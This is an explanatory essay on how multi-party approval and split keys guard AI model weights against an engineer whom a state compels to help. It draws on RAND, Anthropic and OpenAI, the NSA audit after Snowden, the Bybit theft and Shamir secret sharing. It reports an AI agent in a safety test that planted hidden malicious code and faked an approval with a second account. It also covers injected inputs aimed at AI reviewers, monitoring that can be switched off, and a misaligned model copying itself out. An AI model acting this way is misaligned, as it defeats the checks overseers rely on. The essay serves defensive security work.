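# Multi-party authorization and split keys: preventing the release of AI model weights by one compelled engineer

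## What a state can demand from one engineer

Multi-party authorization is a rule, enforced by software or hardware, that a sensitive action needs the approval of at least two people. With a split key, several people each hold a piece of one cryptographic key, which works only when enough pieces are combined. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, can use both to protect their models' weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

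Multi-party authorization and split keys both limit what any one employee can release. They help against a hacker who has stolen an employee's login and against an employee who tries to steal the weights. Compulsion is a harder case, in which a state uses legal orders or threats to press a person to hand over a thing, perform an act or disclose knowledge. A legal order directs a named person to produce or do something, and refusal is punishable by a fine or prison. A border search lets officers inspect the devices a traveller carries. Detention keeps the person in custody, away from colleagues, while officers make their demands.

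### Why one copy is enough

The research organization RAND (2024) focused its study of AI security on weights because they embody almost everything that is expensive about making a model. By the estimates it collected, training GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years (a GPU is a type of computing chip) and a reported $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. Someone with a copy of the weights skips all of that and needs only the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, and computing power to run it. A thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words.

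A developer also cannot supervise a stolen copy, or revoke it as it could a stolen password. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warns in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that a thief could run the weights on outside machines, beyond the company's monitoring and safeguards. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked irreversibly.

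Copies of a model's weights exist in several places. Storage systems hold finished models and the intermediate versions that engineers save during training. Training clusters hold the weights while they are still changing. Serving machines load the weights into memory to answer users, and a popular model needs many of these machines. Some of them belong to other companies. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, for example, lists its leading model at the time as available through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. Customers expect a model to be online at all times, which limits how far a developer can isolate the machines.

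The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, which RAND expects to make unauthorized copying easier to notice or prevent. This advantage is modest, because two terabytes fit on a portable drive and cross a one-gigabit connection in about four and a half hours. It may be more useful to the defender that hardly anyone has to read the weights. Most uses of a model need only an interface that takes in a question and returns an answer, so a developer can keep the number of people with direct access small. A state that wants the weights would then have reason to put pressure on those people.

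### Four things a state can compel

A state can take an object from an engineer, such as her laptop or the hardware token she uses to log in, which officers might keep at an airport. It can demand a secret, such as the laptop's password or her share of a split key. It can also demand an act, for example by having an officer sit beside her while she logs in and approves a colleague's request for access to the weights. Finally, it can demand knowledge, such as how the company stores its weights and which colleagues run the storage.

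A company can cancel a seized credential, but not an act that an engineer has already been forced to perform. Once it learns of the seizure, it can disable a token or change a password so that the state can no longer use it. A forced act uses the engineer's real authority, and the logs show a valid employee on an approved device. Its effects can also outlast her detention. If she changes code so that a routine process later copies the weights to the wrong place, the state no longer needs her when the copying happens.

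A company cannot revoke what an engineer knows either. Nobody can memorize terabytes of weights, but an engineer can remember smaller pieces of valuable information. RAND observes that a model's architecture is compact enough to leave a company "in the mind of an engineer", and that many more people need to know it than need the weights. The same is true of algorithmic insights, the techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper to build.

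Any defence against this kind of pressure can be tested by asking what the state would hold after one person cooperated fully. The test deliberately gives no credit for courage, a good lawyer or a well-rehearsed refusal, because a company cannot know in advance who will hold out under threat. If the engineer's laptop contains the weights, the state holds the model. If she can read the weights whenever she likes, the state holds the model as soon as she has copied them out. If she needs a colleague's approval, the state can get only what that colleague will approve when a request looks normal.

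Controls that prevent an engineer from releasing the weights alone also protect her, since there is little point in threatening someone who cannot release them. That protection depends on the state believing that she cannot. Officers who suspect that she has a way around the controls may keep pressing her, and she cannot easily prove that she doesn't.

### The thief and the bribed insider

Much of ordinary security assumes that an attacker lacks authorized access and has to break in, which gives the company a chance to catch him at each step. Several of the controls that Anthropic listed in February 2026 rest on this assumption. Hardware login keys defeat fake login pages, and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts limits how long a stolen credential is useful. Neither does much against an engineer whom the state compels to use her own machine and key and to log in again every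 hour. Another listed control, which rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, does more, at least if the state makes her work from outside the office.

A bribed insider has the authority, but has also chosen to take the bribe and wants to hide it. Employers look for signs of that choice in background checks, unexplained money or odd working hours. In October 2026, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reported on an alleged attempt to make recordings at OpenAI, which researchers took as a reason for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. Programmes that look for such signs are meant for threats like secret recording, where the person responsible fears discovery.

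A compelled engineer may be entirely loyal, with a clean record that any vetting would confirm, and would be glad if the company noticed the coercion. But an officer may be watching her screen and reading her messages, which makes it dangerous to raise the alarm. The state may also have picked her by name. Engineers sign papers, speak at conferences and list their employers in public profiles, so a government can find out roughly who does what at a company and wait until one of them, or a close relative, comes within its reach. The company can remove this risk only by changing what she is able to do, not by hiring better.

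### Attacker classes and security levels

Developers and policymakers often use a scale that RAND set out in 2024 to describe how well a company protects its weights. The scale sorts attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and assigns each class a security level (SL) that should probably be enough to stop it.

| Level | Attackers the level is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
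| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy opportunities |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, mainly states |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND describes the attacker classes as thresholds along a continuum. The scale is based mainly on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies, six government security specialists and two specialists in insider threats. The experts estimated which class of attacker could carry out which kind of attack, and RAND took a rough average. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. The levels are therefore informed judgements about what should suffice, and nobody has measured how often an SL4 defence stops an SL4 attacker.

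The compelled engineer does not fit neatly into any one row. Insiders appear at SL3, next to criminal gangs, which is about right for a disgruntled employee acting alone. But an engineer compelled by a state combines an insider's access with the patience, legal powers and technical help of the attackers at SL4 or SL5. A company that can stop every lone insider could therefore still lose its weights through a compelled engineer.

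### What developers say they defend against

Anthropic introduced a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its report on them lists six routes by which an attacker might reach the weights, and includes "coercing employees to assist in attacks" under physical attacks. The report puts state-compromised insiders out of scope, along with "sophisticated insiders" and state attackers who target the company specifically. Anthropic therefore does not promise protection against the attackers most likely to coerce an employee.

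Whether an insider counts as sophisticated depends on access, not skill. A "basic" insider has no access to the systems that process model weights, while a sophisticated one has standing access or can request it for a limited time. An engineer whom a state would find worth compelling to get at the weights is almost by definition sophisticated. ASL-3 covers attacks by criminal gangs, but if a gang coerced her, she would still fall outside the standard because of the access her job gives her. ASL-3 does include two-party control over access to weights, which should make her harder to use, but Anthropic does not claim that this is enough against a state.

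The exclusion used to be narrower. Until 14 May 2025, the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). On that date, in the same month it launched Opus 4, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders.

The company's reasons for excluding state attackers have also changed. In 2025 the standard left out targeted state programmes because further testing should confirm that the model would not add meaningfully to their ability to do harm. That makes sense for the danger ASL-3 mainly addresses, which is people with basic technical training getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A state with its own weapons scientists gains less from such help. But the reason is weak if the state wants the model for its industry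 or intelligence services. By February 2026 the company said more bluntly that defence against nation-state attackers and sophisticated insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, recommends a much higher standard for the whole industry. Once AI systems can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, a developer should be able to argue that theft of its weights, even by groups backed by top-tier states, will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic expects this to require security roughly in line with SL4. The developer should also be able to show that malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not do much more harm than before, and its controls should apply to everyone, including the chief executive. The policy is written for malicious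 insiders, but a control strong enough to stop a malicious chief executive would also stop a loyal engineer under duress. SL4 is still one level below the security needed against a capable state's top-priority operations, and an attempt to obtain a frontier model might well be one of them.

Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own. For the same stage, it has a more modest plan to run research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers and keep central logs of all critical development work, which AI systems would search for signs of trouble, including worrying behaviour by insiders. A compelled engineer will be hard to detect from these logs if what she does under orders looks like her normal work.

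The security appendix of the next risk report, in August 2026, again excludes sophisticated insiders and nation-state attackers with novel attack methods from its scope, according to the blog review *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). According to the appendix, stealing the weights also becomes relatively more attractive as a developer closes the other ways of extracting a model's abilities, for instance by checking customers more strictly. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, read the appendix the same way and thought the position inadequate, given that Anthropic now had an internal model more capable than any it had released.

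Anthropic's practice has gone further than its stated scope. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 31 August 2026) describes a hardening campaign that began in April and for a time involved roughly 150 product engineers. Among other changes, the campaign reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data, and set computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Each employee who loses standing access to the weights is one fewer person whose cooperation would be enough to reach them. Anthropic does not say how many such accounts remain.

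The August appendix makes the sweeping judgement, repeated in the blog review, that no frontier AI developer, including Anthropic, can currently stop sophisticated insiders and advanced state attackers. That is one competitor's view of the rest. The companies do take state espionage seriously enough to hire people to counter it. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reported in November that OpenAI and Anthropic were both hiring from the American intelligence services, with OpenAI reportedly taking people from the CIA. Former intelligence officers may well spot an approach to an employee sooner than ordinary security staff would. But hiring them is little evidence of whether the company's systems would refuse a request from an engineer who has already given in.

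## Two-person approval for access to weights

Under two-person approval, an engineer whom a state compels to release the weights can only request access, and a colleague must still approve the request. The protection depends mostly on that colleague, who is probably honest but busy. The request may also look like any other.

The American military applies the same rule to nuclear weapons. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. The Defense Department's definition of the rule also requires each person to be able to recognize an incorrect or unauthorized step in the task, so a guard who doesn't understand a technician's work does not count as the second person.

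Anthropic's July 2023 post *Frontier Model Security* proposed two-person approval for all systems used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models. Anthropic cited vaults that open only with two people's keys, and similar review rules in manufacturing, food safety, medical devices and finance. It said that major technology companies already used such controls against insiders and advanced attackers, and that small AI labs could do so too. The two-party control that Anthropic described in May 2025 as part of ASL-3 is narrower and covers employees who need access to model weights.

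### One request, from login to expiry

Suppose an engineer has to find out why a saved copy of a model fails to load. Under the 2023 proposal, nobody has persistent access to critical production systems, so she has to request access each time she needs to open the file.

The compelled engineer first logs in with a physical security key, which an officer can make her use. She then writes a justification for the request, which gives her colleague something to judge and leaves a record. But she can write a convincing one, and if the state is willing to wait, she can make the request when a real task requires the weights.

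A second person must then authorize the request. Anthropic specifies that this happens at the time of the request, so an earlier approval does not count. This is the only step that requires action by someone the state may not control.

If the colleague agrees, the system opens access for a limited period, then closes it automatically. The company's central logs record security events, and software searches them for anomalies. Anthropic argues that two-party control makes this monitoring easier because there is less access to watch. The company may learn from the logs which account was used to take the weights, but only afterwards.

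Approval in this design covers a period of access, during which the colleague who approved it does not necessarily see what the engineer does with the weights. How much she could copy depends on the length of the grant and the speed of the connection. A one-hour grant is too short to copy a two-terabyte model at one gigabit per second, but at ten gigabits per second the transfer takes less than half an hour. Anthropic does not say how long its grants last. It introduced what it called preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth alongside two-party control, and hopes eventually to set them low enough that a thief would struggle to copy the weights before somebody noticed.

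### What other developers and the SL5 draft require

OpenAI described a similar system in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024). Employees request access through an internal service called AccessManager. Access to storage that holds weights requires approval from more than one party, and it expires. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) included a level of protection at which, with exceptions for business need, nobody outside the core research team could access raw model weights alone. That restriction did not cover the core team, whose members a state would probably find most useful. Neither document reports how often approvers refuse a request.

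*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter version. Developers would require dual authorization for sensitive commands and actions, especially those that involve the most capable models or the cryptographic keys that protect them. A company could enforce this with an approval workflow or by splitting a key between people. The standard is a preliminary draft that adapts a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the American standards agency. It was published in March by a non-profit task force that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

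For operations on weights, at least one of the two people must be a custodian, the most heavily vetted of five grades of staff. Candidates for every grade fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for American security clearances. For the top two grades, the company also interviews candidates and their references. It rescreens custodians every 13 months, closely monitors their use of restricted systems and limits what they may do after they leave.

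If the state compels an ordinary engineer, her request now needs approval from a custodian whose job is to guard the weights, which is safer than approval from whichever colleague is online. But if the state compels the custodian, it again needs only one ordinary approval, and a small group of custodians is easier to identify than a whole engineering department. Vetting does little to prevent this. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that a private company can vet people well enough against sophisticated adversaries, and give this as a reason for dual authorization.

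The draft applies a similar rule to the secure areas, where two authorized people must be present at all times. Only custodians may enter unescorted. A custodian must stay with everybody else, including suppliers and staff of the second-highest grade. Visitors and staff enter through two interlocking doors with sensors that detect a second person slipping in behind the first.

The draft also bans interactive coding inside the most protected systems, where software accesses the weights directly. Developers must test and sign all code before it runs there. An engineer with an approved session could then run only code that others had already examined, which is a large improvement on giving her unsupervised access to the files for a limited time. It would also slow down research. The task force's contributors include security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic, though the draft notes that listing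 them does not imply their endorsement.

### How one person can still get through

**Emergency access.** Services can fail at night, when approvers are asleep. NIST's commentary on dual authorization warns organizations to consider cases where safety requires an immediate response. Companies often handle these cases with a "break-glass" account, which lets one person act at once and explain later. An officer who knows about such an account will tell the engineer to use it. In May 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining work, so it evidently still had some.

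A company can make the emergency account less dangerous by limiting what it can do. The engineer on call needs to restart machines, cut off a network or shut a service down, none of which requires permission to read or copy the weights. If a repair does require reading them, she can wake a second person to approve it, because an hour's outage does much less damage than the permanent loss of a model.

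**Administrators of the approval system.** An administrator of the software that counts approvals doesn't need a colleague's consent if she can add a name to the list of approvers, reduce the required number from two to one, or give her own account direct access to storage. If she can create accounts, she can also approve her own request from a second account.

An AI agent faked an approval in a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had removed the models' usual safeguards and given them internet access. According to the blog review *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the agent submitted a change with hidden malicious code to an open-source project, then used a second account it controlled to make the change look approved. Requiring approval from two accounts therefore doesn't ensure that two people approved. A developer has to tie each approver's account to a known employee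 and a separate physical key.

The same review describes an apparent accident at Anthropic. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting disabled the filters that block dangerous biology questions for all traffic from the company's human-feedback vendors, and also disabled the log of what the filters would have caught. The incident did not involve weights, but a similar setting in an approval system would let one administrator remove both the check and the evidence. Changes to the list of approvers, the rules and the logging should therefore also require two people, and the logs should be stored where the system's administrators cannot delete them.

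The machines that serve a model have to load its weights at any hour without waiting for human approval, so their software has standing access even where no employee does. An engineer who can change that software without review may be able to make it copy the weights for her without filing a request.

Anthropic requires additional reviews for some changes to the code repositories that contain weights and security infrastructure, and the protection depends heavily on which changes are covered. It also requires cryptographic signatures on changes and assigns critical parts of the code to particular teams. The company uses Claude to help review routine changes, including minor updates to changes that a reviewer has already approved. An engineer under orders might submit a harmless change, get it approved, and then put the harmful line in the update. By August 2026 Anthropic had automated review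 of infrastructure code before it takes effect. Against a state with time to prepare, it matters a good deal whether a person also reads each of those changes, because signatures on the code that runs on weights are of little help if the people who sign it have not read it.

**Contractors and cloud staff.** In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a handful of contractors, employed by firms that label data for it, had obtained an access key through a software flaw. They used the key to run models they didn't need for their work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company found out from an outside tip, after the route had been open for several weeks. It contained the problem within 90 minutes, and the contractors did not reach any weights. But Anthropic conceded that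 its February risk assessment had not considered these platforms as a source of risk, and an approval rule cannot protect a route that its designers overlooked.

Cloud companies are a harder case because they own some of the machines that run the weights. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that executives at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could give their own people physical access to machines holding Claude's weights. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the company extends its ASL-3 protections to all cloud environments. Another Anthropic employee counted the cloud companies' staff as insiders, but doubted that thousands of them had authorized access to weights. Habryka objected that what matters is who can touch or log in to the machines, not who is authorized to. He estimated that this reading of "sophisticated insider" covers 2,000 to 3,000 people, while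 he and others had assumed 50 to 100.

Habryka was worried about corporate espionage, which he thought unlikely but possible. His distinction matters even more when a state can compel people to act. A data centre technician can receive a legal order just as an AI engineer can, and if he can access the machine directly, he bypasses the developer's approval queue. Anthropic says its partners must have equivalent controls, including approval for access to deployed models and code review by several people. Clinton declined to discuss particular partnerships, so outsiders have to take this largely on trust.

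**Approval by habit.** The colleague may approve the request without checking it. Anthropic has some evidence on how this happens, from employees who review the commands that its coding agent wants to run. In the February 2026 edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), the company judged this review weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. It thought reviewers probably stop being careful because they almost never find anything malicious. Most users also let the agent make code changes and run simple commands without asking.

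Approving a colleague's access to weights is more serious than approving a line of code, and people may well take more care over it. But careless approval is still a risk, because nearly every request an approver sees will be honest. She also knows the person asking, and may not want to delay his work or appear to distrust him. A developer could occasionally send test requests that approvers should refuse, and count how many they approve. That rate would be better evidence of the control's strength than any description of the workflow.

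### When two approvers count as one

Let *p* be the chance that a state gets one engineer to request access to the weights, and *q* the chance that a second person then approves the request. The state succeeds with probability *p* × *q*. In a hypothetical case where both are 10 percent, two-person approval cuts the risk from 10 percent to 1 percent. If *q* is instead 90 percent, the risk falls only to 9 percent. The protection therefore depends on how likely the second person is to refuse after the first has given in, as well as on the number of approvers.

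Two colleagues in one office make a poor pair of approvers, because police who enter the building can detain both, put them in separate rooms and tell each that the other has agreed. Two people under one manager are also a poor pair, even if they work far apart, because the manager can instruct both. The state may then need to compel only the manager, and the subordinates may never learn that anything was wrong. Refusing is harder still if the manager also decides their pay.

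A better approver works in a different office and reports to a different part of the company. But someone who knows nothing about the requester's project cannot tell a sensible reason from a made-up one, and so fails the military's test of being able to recognize an unauthorized step. The most useful second person is probably an engineer from another team who understands the systems but has no obligation to the requester. She should also be able to reach the requester by video, although the call may not reveal that he is being coerced, since an officer could be standing behind the camera.

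Knowing when an employee is travelling would help an approver decide when to be suspicious. Thiergart and colleagues propose requiring staff in the second-highest grade to report their travel. A company could use those reports to automatically refuse any request for weights from an employee who is abroad, whatever reason he gives. This would not depend on a colleague noticing fear in a text message, and the employee could truthfully tell an officer who demands access that the company would refuse the request.

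The NIST commentary also suggests rotating the duty of approval to make collusion harder. Having the system pick the approver at random when a request arrives works even better against compulsion, because the state then cannot know in advance whom else to press. But a requester who is refused must not be able to keep trying other approvers. If five colleagues each have an independent 20 percent chance of approving a bad request, the chance that at least one will approve it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. One refusal should therefore block the request until a security officer has looked into it.

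### An AI system as the second approver

An AI reviewer is an obvious remedy for fatigue among human reviewers. It can read every request at any hour, compare it with the engineer's recent work and check whether the requested access fits the stated reason. Officers also cannot coerce it through detention or threats to family, as they could a human reviewer.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems can spot suspicious actions. Anthropic tested a supervisor, built on Claude Opus 4.5, that watches its coding agents for misaligned behaviour. The supervisor caught 91 percent of 187 subtle attacks in synthetic records. It also caught all 37 simpler attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, 98 percent of 46 attacks from another set, and all five real records that researchers had edited by hand to include something malicious. In daily use it flagged around 10,000 items a week. Another AI system filtered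 out common false alarms, and a researcher read about 20 transcripts a week.

Anthropic called this an early pilot evaluation, and it did not test the filter for false alarms. The attacks also came from AI agents, whereas a compelled engineer's request may be identical to one she made last week, in which case neither a human nor an AI reviewer could detect the coercion from the request. An AI reviewer is more useful after she has been given access, when it can compare her actions with her stated plan and cut off her access if they differ.

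If one engineer writes the AI reviewer's instructions, sets its threshold for refusal and can switch it off, the state needs to compel only her, and the company has replaced two people with one. The person requesting access may also have some control over the reviewer, since it reads the justification she writes. Thiergart and colleagues warn about inputs designed to compromise AI systems that review code, and a justification field could contain such an input too. According to the blog review of the August report, Anthropic's internal monitoring can still be disabled in simple ways that the company described only in the unredacted version.

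Another problem arises if the AI reviewer is the model whose weights it guards. The SL5 draft counts a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat, so letting the model approve requests would give a possible insider one of the two votes. These objections are weaker if the AI system can only refuse or delay a request, and two people still have to approve it. A corrupted reviewer could then remove a layer of checking and perhaps delay work, but it could not supply a missing approval.

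### The NSA after Snowden

Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents from the systems of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. In June 2013 the agency began Secure-the-Net, a programme of 40 initiatives against insider threats, including two-person access to data centres and machine rooms.

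Congress later asked for an audit. The resulting report, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), covers seven of the 40 initiatives. The auditors chose those seven because they presented a higher risk. From January to July 2016, they worked at four sites: Washington, Texas, the Utah Data Center and a laboratory at North Carolina State University. They read policies and logs, interviewed managers and tried to get into the server racks.

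The agency had fully implemented two of the seven initiatives and partly implemented two others, including two-person access. The auditors found that staff followed consistent processes to authorize entry to the rooms, but at three of the four sites they found unlocked server racks and sensitive equipment inside. The agency had no guidance on key management and did not sufficiently oversee people and equipment once they were in the room. Two people had to agree to open the door, but after that one of them might have had unobserved access to the servers whenever the other looked away. An AI developer makes the same mistake if it requires two approvals to open a session but does not monitor what happens during it.

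The other failures concerned the users with the most access. The agency did not extend two-stage authentication to all its high-risk administrators, and did not fully deploy technology to monitor privileged users. It reported cutting the number of privileged users, but could not document the original number. After it made some of them reapply for access, the number rose steadily. It also declared a reduction after comparing the number of requests to move data on removable media with an unsupported estimate.

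In June 2015 the agency told Congress that it had completed 34 of the 40 initiatives. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General found that the agency had declared some of them complete after only partial progress. Managers answered that they had acted in a hurry after a serious breach, that they had reduced the risk, and that nobody could eliminate it.

The audit shows that, despite three years, a large budget and a recent disaster, the agency had not applied the rule everywhere it was supposed to. The evidence is limited, because the auditors did not choose the sites as a statistical sample, the public version is heavily redacted, and nobody measured whether two-person control had stopped a theft. Still, the finding is a reason to be cautious about a developer's own list of controls. In August 2026 Anthropic again listed two-party approval for access to weights among ten controls,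 but it redacted caveats on six of the ten, and the public version does not identify which six.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in the cryptocurrency ether from the exchange Bybit, even though several people had to approve the transfer, each on a separate signing device. None of the signers was dishonest, and nobody had threatened them. The wallet needed a quorum of signatures, much as a split key needs a quorum of shares.

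Sygnia and Verichains, security firms that Bybit hired, traced the attack to Safe, which supplied the wallet software. The attackers had compromised a Safe developer's computer and used his access to alter the web page on which customers review their transactions. The altered page worked normally for everyone except Bybit. When Bybit's staff began a routine transfer out of an offline wallet, the page showed the signers the transaction they expected but sent a different one to their devices. Signing it replaced the program that controlled the wallet with the attackers' own. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. About two minutes after the theft, the attackers restored the original page. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

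The devices displayed data about the real transaction, but in a technical form that was hard to compare with the transfer on the web page. The signers were separate people with separate keys, but they made the same mistake because they all relied on the same page. In terms of the earlier calculation, *q* was close to one. Adding two more signers who looked at that page would probably not have changed the outcome.

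A system that guards weights could fail in the same way. An approver might see a request to inspect one file for an hour, while the software behind the approval page grants permission to copy a whole storage area. The state could then bypass both the engineer who handles the weights and her approver by compelling whoever maintains the page, perhaps at an outside supplier whose staff the developer has never vetted. To prevent this, the approver's own device should show, in words she can understand, which files the request covers, who will receive access, how long the access will last and where the data may go. The storage system should then refuse anything beyond the exact terms she signed.

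## Splitting a key so that a quorum must act

Whoever administers the approval software can get around two-person approval by changing its settings. To prevent this, the developer can encrypt the weights and divide the key among several holders, so that nobody can read the weights until enough of them take part. If too few do, an administrator can't recover the key by changing a setting, because their shares don't contain enough information to calculate it.

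The quorum is the number of holders who must take part, written *k* of *n*. With a quorum of 3 of 5, any three of the five holders can use the key, but fewer than three cannot. A state that gets one engineer's full cooperation has one share and still needs two more.

### Why developers split the key and not the file

Cutting the weights themselves into five parts, one for each holder, would give every holder a readable fifth of the model, and losing one part would ruin the whole. Secret-sharing schemes avoid both problems, but they make every share as large as the secret. Five shares of a two-terabyte model would take up ten terabytes, and three holders would have to send a total of six terabytes each time an engineer needed the file.

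Key wrapping, which means encrypting one key with another, lets developers avoid moving so much data. The developer generates a random 32-byte data key and uses it to encrypt the weights with a fast cipher such as AES. It then encrypts the data key with a master key and stores the result next to the file. Each holder has a share of the master key only. A quorum uses the master key to decrypt the data key, and a machine then uses the data key to decrypt the weights.

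If each saved version of a model has its own data key, the quorum can unlock one version without unlocking the others. Replacing the master key also takes little computation, because the developer has to re-encrypt only the small data keys. But this doesn't stop a thief who has already obtained a data key, because he no longer needs the master key. To shut him out, the developer has to re-encrypt the model file and delete every old copy, and even that is too late if he has already copied the encrypted file.

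Key wrapping protects weights in storage. Serving machines cannot wait for a quorum each time they load the weights, so releasing keys to them needs separate controls.

### From padlocks to polynomials

If a company splits a 256-bit master key the obvious way, into four 64-bit pieces, three holders who pool their pieces have only 64 bits left to guess. A state with enough computers could search all the possibilities. If one holder loses her piece, the company must do the same search to recover its own key.

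The mathematician C. L. Liu described a physical version of the problem in 1968. Eleven scientists want to lock documents in a cabinet so that any six of them can open it but no five can. *Optimal Threshold Padlock Systems* (2020) gives the classical answer of 462 padlocks, with 252 keys for each scientist.

For every group of five scientists, the cabinet needs a padlock that none of the five can open. Two different groups cannot share a padlock, because together they contain at least six people, and any six must be able to open every padlock. There are 462 ways to choose five scientists from eleven, so the cabinet needs 462 padlocks. Each scientist needs keys to the 252 padlocks that block groups of five drawn from his ten colleagues. With 21 scientists and a quorum of 11, the same argument gives 352,716 padlocks.

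Liu's answer assumes that the padlocks hang on the door. *Optimal Threshold Padlock Systems* instead describes a sliding bar held back by blocks, each with its own padlock. Removing any six blocks lets the bar slide far enough to open the cabinet, so eleven padlocks with one key each are enough. But in a digital version of Liu's cabinet, with one layer of encryption per padlock, the number of layers would grow as fast as the number of padlocks in the original.

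Adi Shamir solved the problem for digital secrets in 1979, and gave each holder a single number. He used the fact that two points determine a straight line, three points determine a parabola, and in general *k* points determine a polynomial of degree *k* − 1 or less. With one point fewer, infinitely many curves still fit. Salman, Tassa and colleagues (2026), in *Truth, Justice, and Secrecy*, set out the scheme in two procedures:

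- **Share.** The dealer, who knows the secret, picks a random polynomial *f* of degree at most *k* − 1 whose constant term is the secret. Holder number *i* receives the value *f*(*i*).
- **Reconstruct.** Any *k* holders combine their values, find the only polynomial that fits them and read off *f*(0), which is the secret.

All the arithmetic is modulo a prime number, which means that each result is replaced by its remainder after division by that prime. A real system would use a prime larger than any possible key, but 17 is enough for an example.

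Suppose that the secret is 7, the quorum is 3 of 5, and the dealer's random coefficients are 3 and 5. The polynomial is

*f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* + 5*x*² (mod 17).

The first holder gets *f*(1) = 15. The second gets 16, the remainder when *f*(2) = 33 is divided by 17, and the third gets 10, the remainder when *f*(3) = 61 is divided by 17. The fourth and fifth shares are 14 and 11.

To recover the secret from the first three shares, the holders need three multipliers *a*, *b* and *c* such that *a*·*f*(1) + *b*·*f*(2) + *c*·*f*(3) = *f*(0) for every polynomial of degree two or less. It is enough that the equation holds for the polynomials 1, *x* and *x*², since all the others are combinations of these. That gives three conditions:

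*a* + *b* + *c* = 1
*a* + 2*b* + 3*c* = 0
*a* + 4*b* + 9*c* = 0

The solution is *a* = 3, *b* = −3 and *c* = 1. The holders therefore calculate

3·15 − 3·16 + 10 = 7.

A different quorum uses different multipliers and gets the same answer. For holders 3, 4 and 5 the multipliers are 10, −15 and 6, and 10·10 − 15·14 + 6·11 = −44, which is also 7 modulo 17.

Suppose a state has the first two shares, 15 and 16. If the third share is *y*, the secret is 3·15 − 3·16 + *y*, or *y* − 3. Each of the 17 possible values of *y* gives a different secret, and all 17 secrets are equally likely because the dealer chose the coefficients at random. The state therefore knows no more about the secret than it did before it compelled anyone, and a faster computer would not help. Desmedt and Slinko (2019), in *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing*, call this property perfect and note that an earlier scheme by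 George Blakley lacked it.

The remainders are essential to this. In ordinary whole numbers the first two shares would be 15 and 33. Holders who knew that the coefficients were not negative could work out that the secret must be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9.

### Three ways to use the shares

The mathematics guarantees only that fewer than *k* shares are useless. The equipment determines what happens when *k* holders agree and how much a compelled holder can give away.

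| Method | What a compelled holder can surrender | Who could copy the key |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the key in one place | Her share | Anyone who controls the machine where the holders enter their shares |
| HSM with a quorum of smartcards | Her card and PIN, or her approval of one operation | Nobody, if the device works as designed; otherwise someone with a flaw to exploit or a backup to restore |
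| Threshold decryption | Her share, or her part of one decryption | Nobody, unless they gather *k* shares |

The simplest method is for three holders to meet and type their shares into a computer, which calculates the master key. The whole key is then briefly in that computer's memory, so whoever prepared the computer can keep a copy and use it without the holders. *Optimal Threshold Padlock Systems* makes the same objection to splitting the code of a combination lock, since after one opening everybody present knows the code and somebody has to change it. A developer that uses this method should therefore replace the key after each use. This makes the method reasonable for a key that the company expects to need once in several years, but poor for daily work.

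A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that uses a key internally and is built not to export it in readable form. The holders keep smartcards, and the HSM decrypts a data key only when *k* of them have inserted their cards and entered their PINs. In one design, the cards carry shares of a key that the HSM needs to unlock its own storage, so even a faulty device cannot act without enough cards. In another, the HSM already has everything it needs to decrypt the data key, and the cards only prove who is present. The quorum is then a rule in the device's software, and the developer has to ask who can change it, as with any approval system.

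A state that takes one card and its PIN gains one vote toward the quorum, which the company can cancel when it learns of the seizure. But the cardholders may not be able to see what they are approving, as happened to the signers at Bybit. The HSM is also in a particular building, so a state with access to that building needs only the cards.

Threshold decryption never assembles the master key, so no single device holds it. Each holder's own equipment applies her share to the encrypted data key and produces a partial result. A computer called the combiner then joins *k* partial results into the decrypted data key.

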